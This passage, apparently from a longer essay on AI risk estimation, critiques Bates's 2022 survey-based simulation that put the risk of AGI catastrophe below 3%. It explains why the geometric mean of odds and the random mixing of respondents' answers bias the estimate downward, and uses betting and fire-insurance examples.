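The estimates discussed so far put one number on each stage. Bates's 2022 essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* argues that this makes the risk look too high, because people are extremely uncertain about what the numbers should be. It concludes that the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is more likely than not to be below 3%.

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using stages based on Carlsmith's but assuming that AGI is invented and setting no deadline. Bates then simulated 5,000 forecasters, drawing each stage's answer from a randomly chosen respondent and multiplying the answers together. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher.

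The products cluster at the low end because one low answer can lower the product more than one high answer can raise it. Six stages at 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one of them drops to 10%, the product falls to 0.8%, and raising another to 100% brings it only to 1.3%.

The method comes from a 2018 paper on why humans have seen no aliens. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe would contain ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average would be five billion, but finding none would be unsurprising, since there was an even chance of it. In takeover estimates, the uncertain quantity is itself a probability, which changes what the average means.

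Several commenters objected on these grounds. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the probability of the event is 25%, the ordinary average. A bet that pays $80 if the event happens and costs $20 if it doesn't would then gain $5 on average, and anyone who could repeat it many times under the same conditions would make money.

Bates instead summarised the 5,000 products with the geometric mean of the odds, which gives near-zero answers far more influence, and reported a risk of 1.6%. In the betting example, that method gives 9%, so someone who relied on it would expect to lose $11 on average and would turn down a profitable bet. The ordinary average of the 5,000 products was 9.65%, six times the reported risk. Multiplying the average answer for each stage gives 9.74% without a simulation, and the small difference comes mostly from chance and missing answers.

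Some forecasters use the geometric mean of odds to combine different people's estimates of the same event, and there is evidence that this works well. But it is very sensitive to extreme answers when the estimates are products. For the nine complete reviews of Carlsmith's report, it gives 1.3%, which rises to 5.2% if Thorstad's is left out. Similarly, when Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the survey answers for each stage, the 1.6% rose to about 7%.

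The random mixing causes a separate problem. One commenter imagined two forecasters, one who gives each of six stages 10% and one who gives each 99%. Their overall estimates average 47%, but averaging their answers for each stage and then multiplying the averages gives 2.6%.

The effect in the survey was smaller but still large. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers, without mixing, the average product was 17.3% instead of 9.65%. Only ten of the 42 respondents gave any stage less than 10%, and five of them did so more than once. Mixing spreads their low answers among the invented forecasters, more than a third of whom then have at least one. Carlsmith had noticed a similar weakness in a simulation of his own, which sampled from high and low values for his premises and missed some of the correlations between them.

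Bates accepted that correlated answers were the most serious limitation, but was less attached to the 1.6% than to the broader claim that the spread of possible risks matters. That claim is correct when people can find out more before they act. A homeowner who faces a 10% risk of fire might buy expensive insurance. If she learns that a few houses in the street have wiring that makes a fire very likely, and that the rest are safe, she should first check her own wiring. Likewise, research that shows whether AI is easy or hard to control could be very valuable. Until somebody does it, though, the probability of takeover is the average over both possibilities.

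The survey also asked for an overall probability of catastrophe. Bates reports that the answers were about the same as the product of the stage probabilities, which is some evidence against a large effect from splitting the estimate into stages. But respondents gave both on one form, so they may have multiplied their stage probabilities to get the overall figure, as Carlsmith's reviewers seem to have done.

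More recent pairs of figures have the same weakness. For example, the 17.42% estimate from 2026 is an adjusted product, not a separate judgement of the outcome. A better survey would randomly assign half the respondents to estimate the overall probability of takeover before seeing any stages. If their estimates were consistently higher than the products of the other half's stage estimates, splitting the question into stages would be the likely cause, though the survey wouldn't show which half was closer to the truth.
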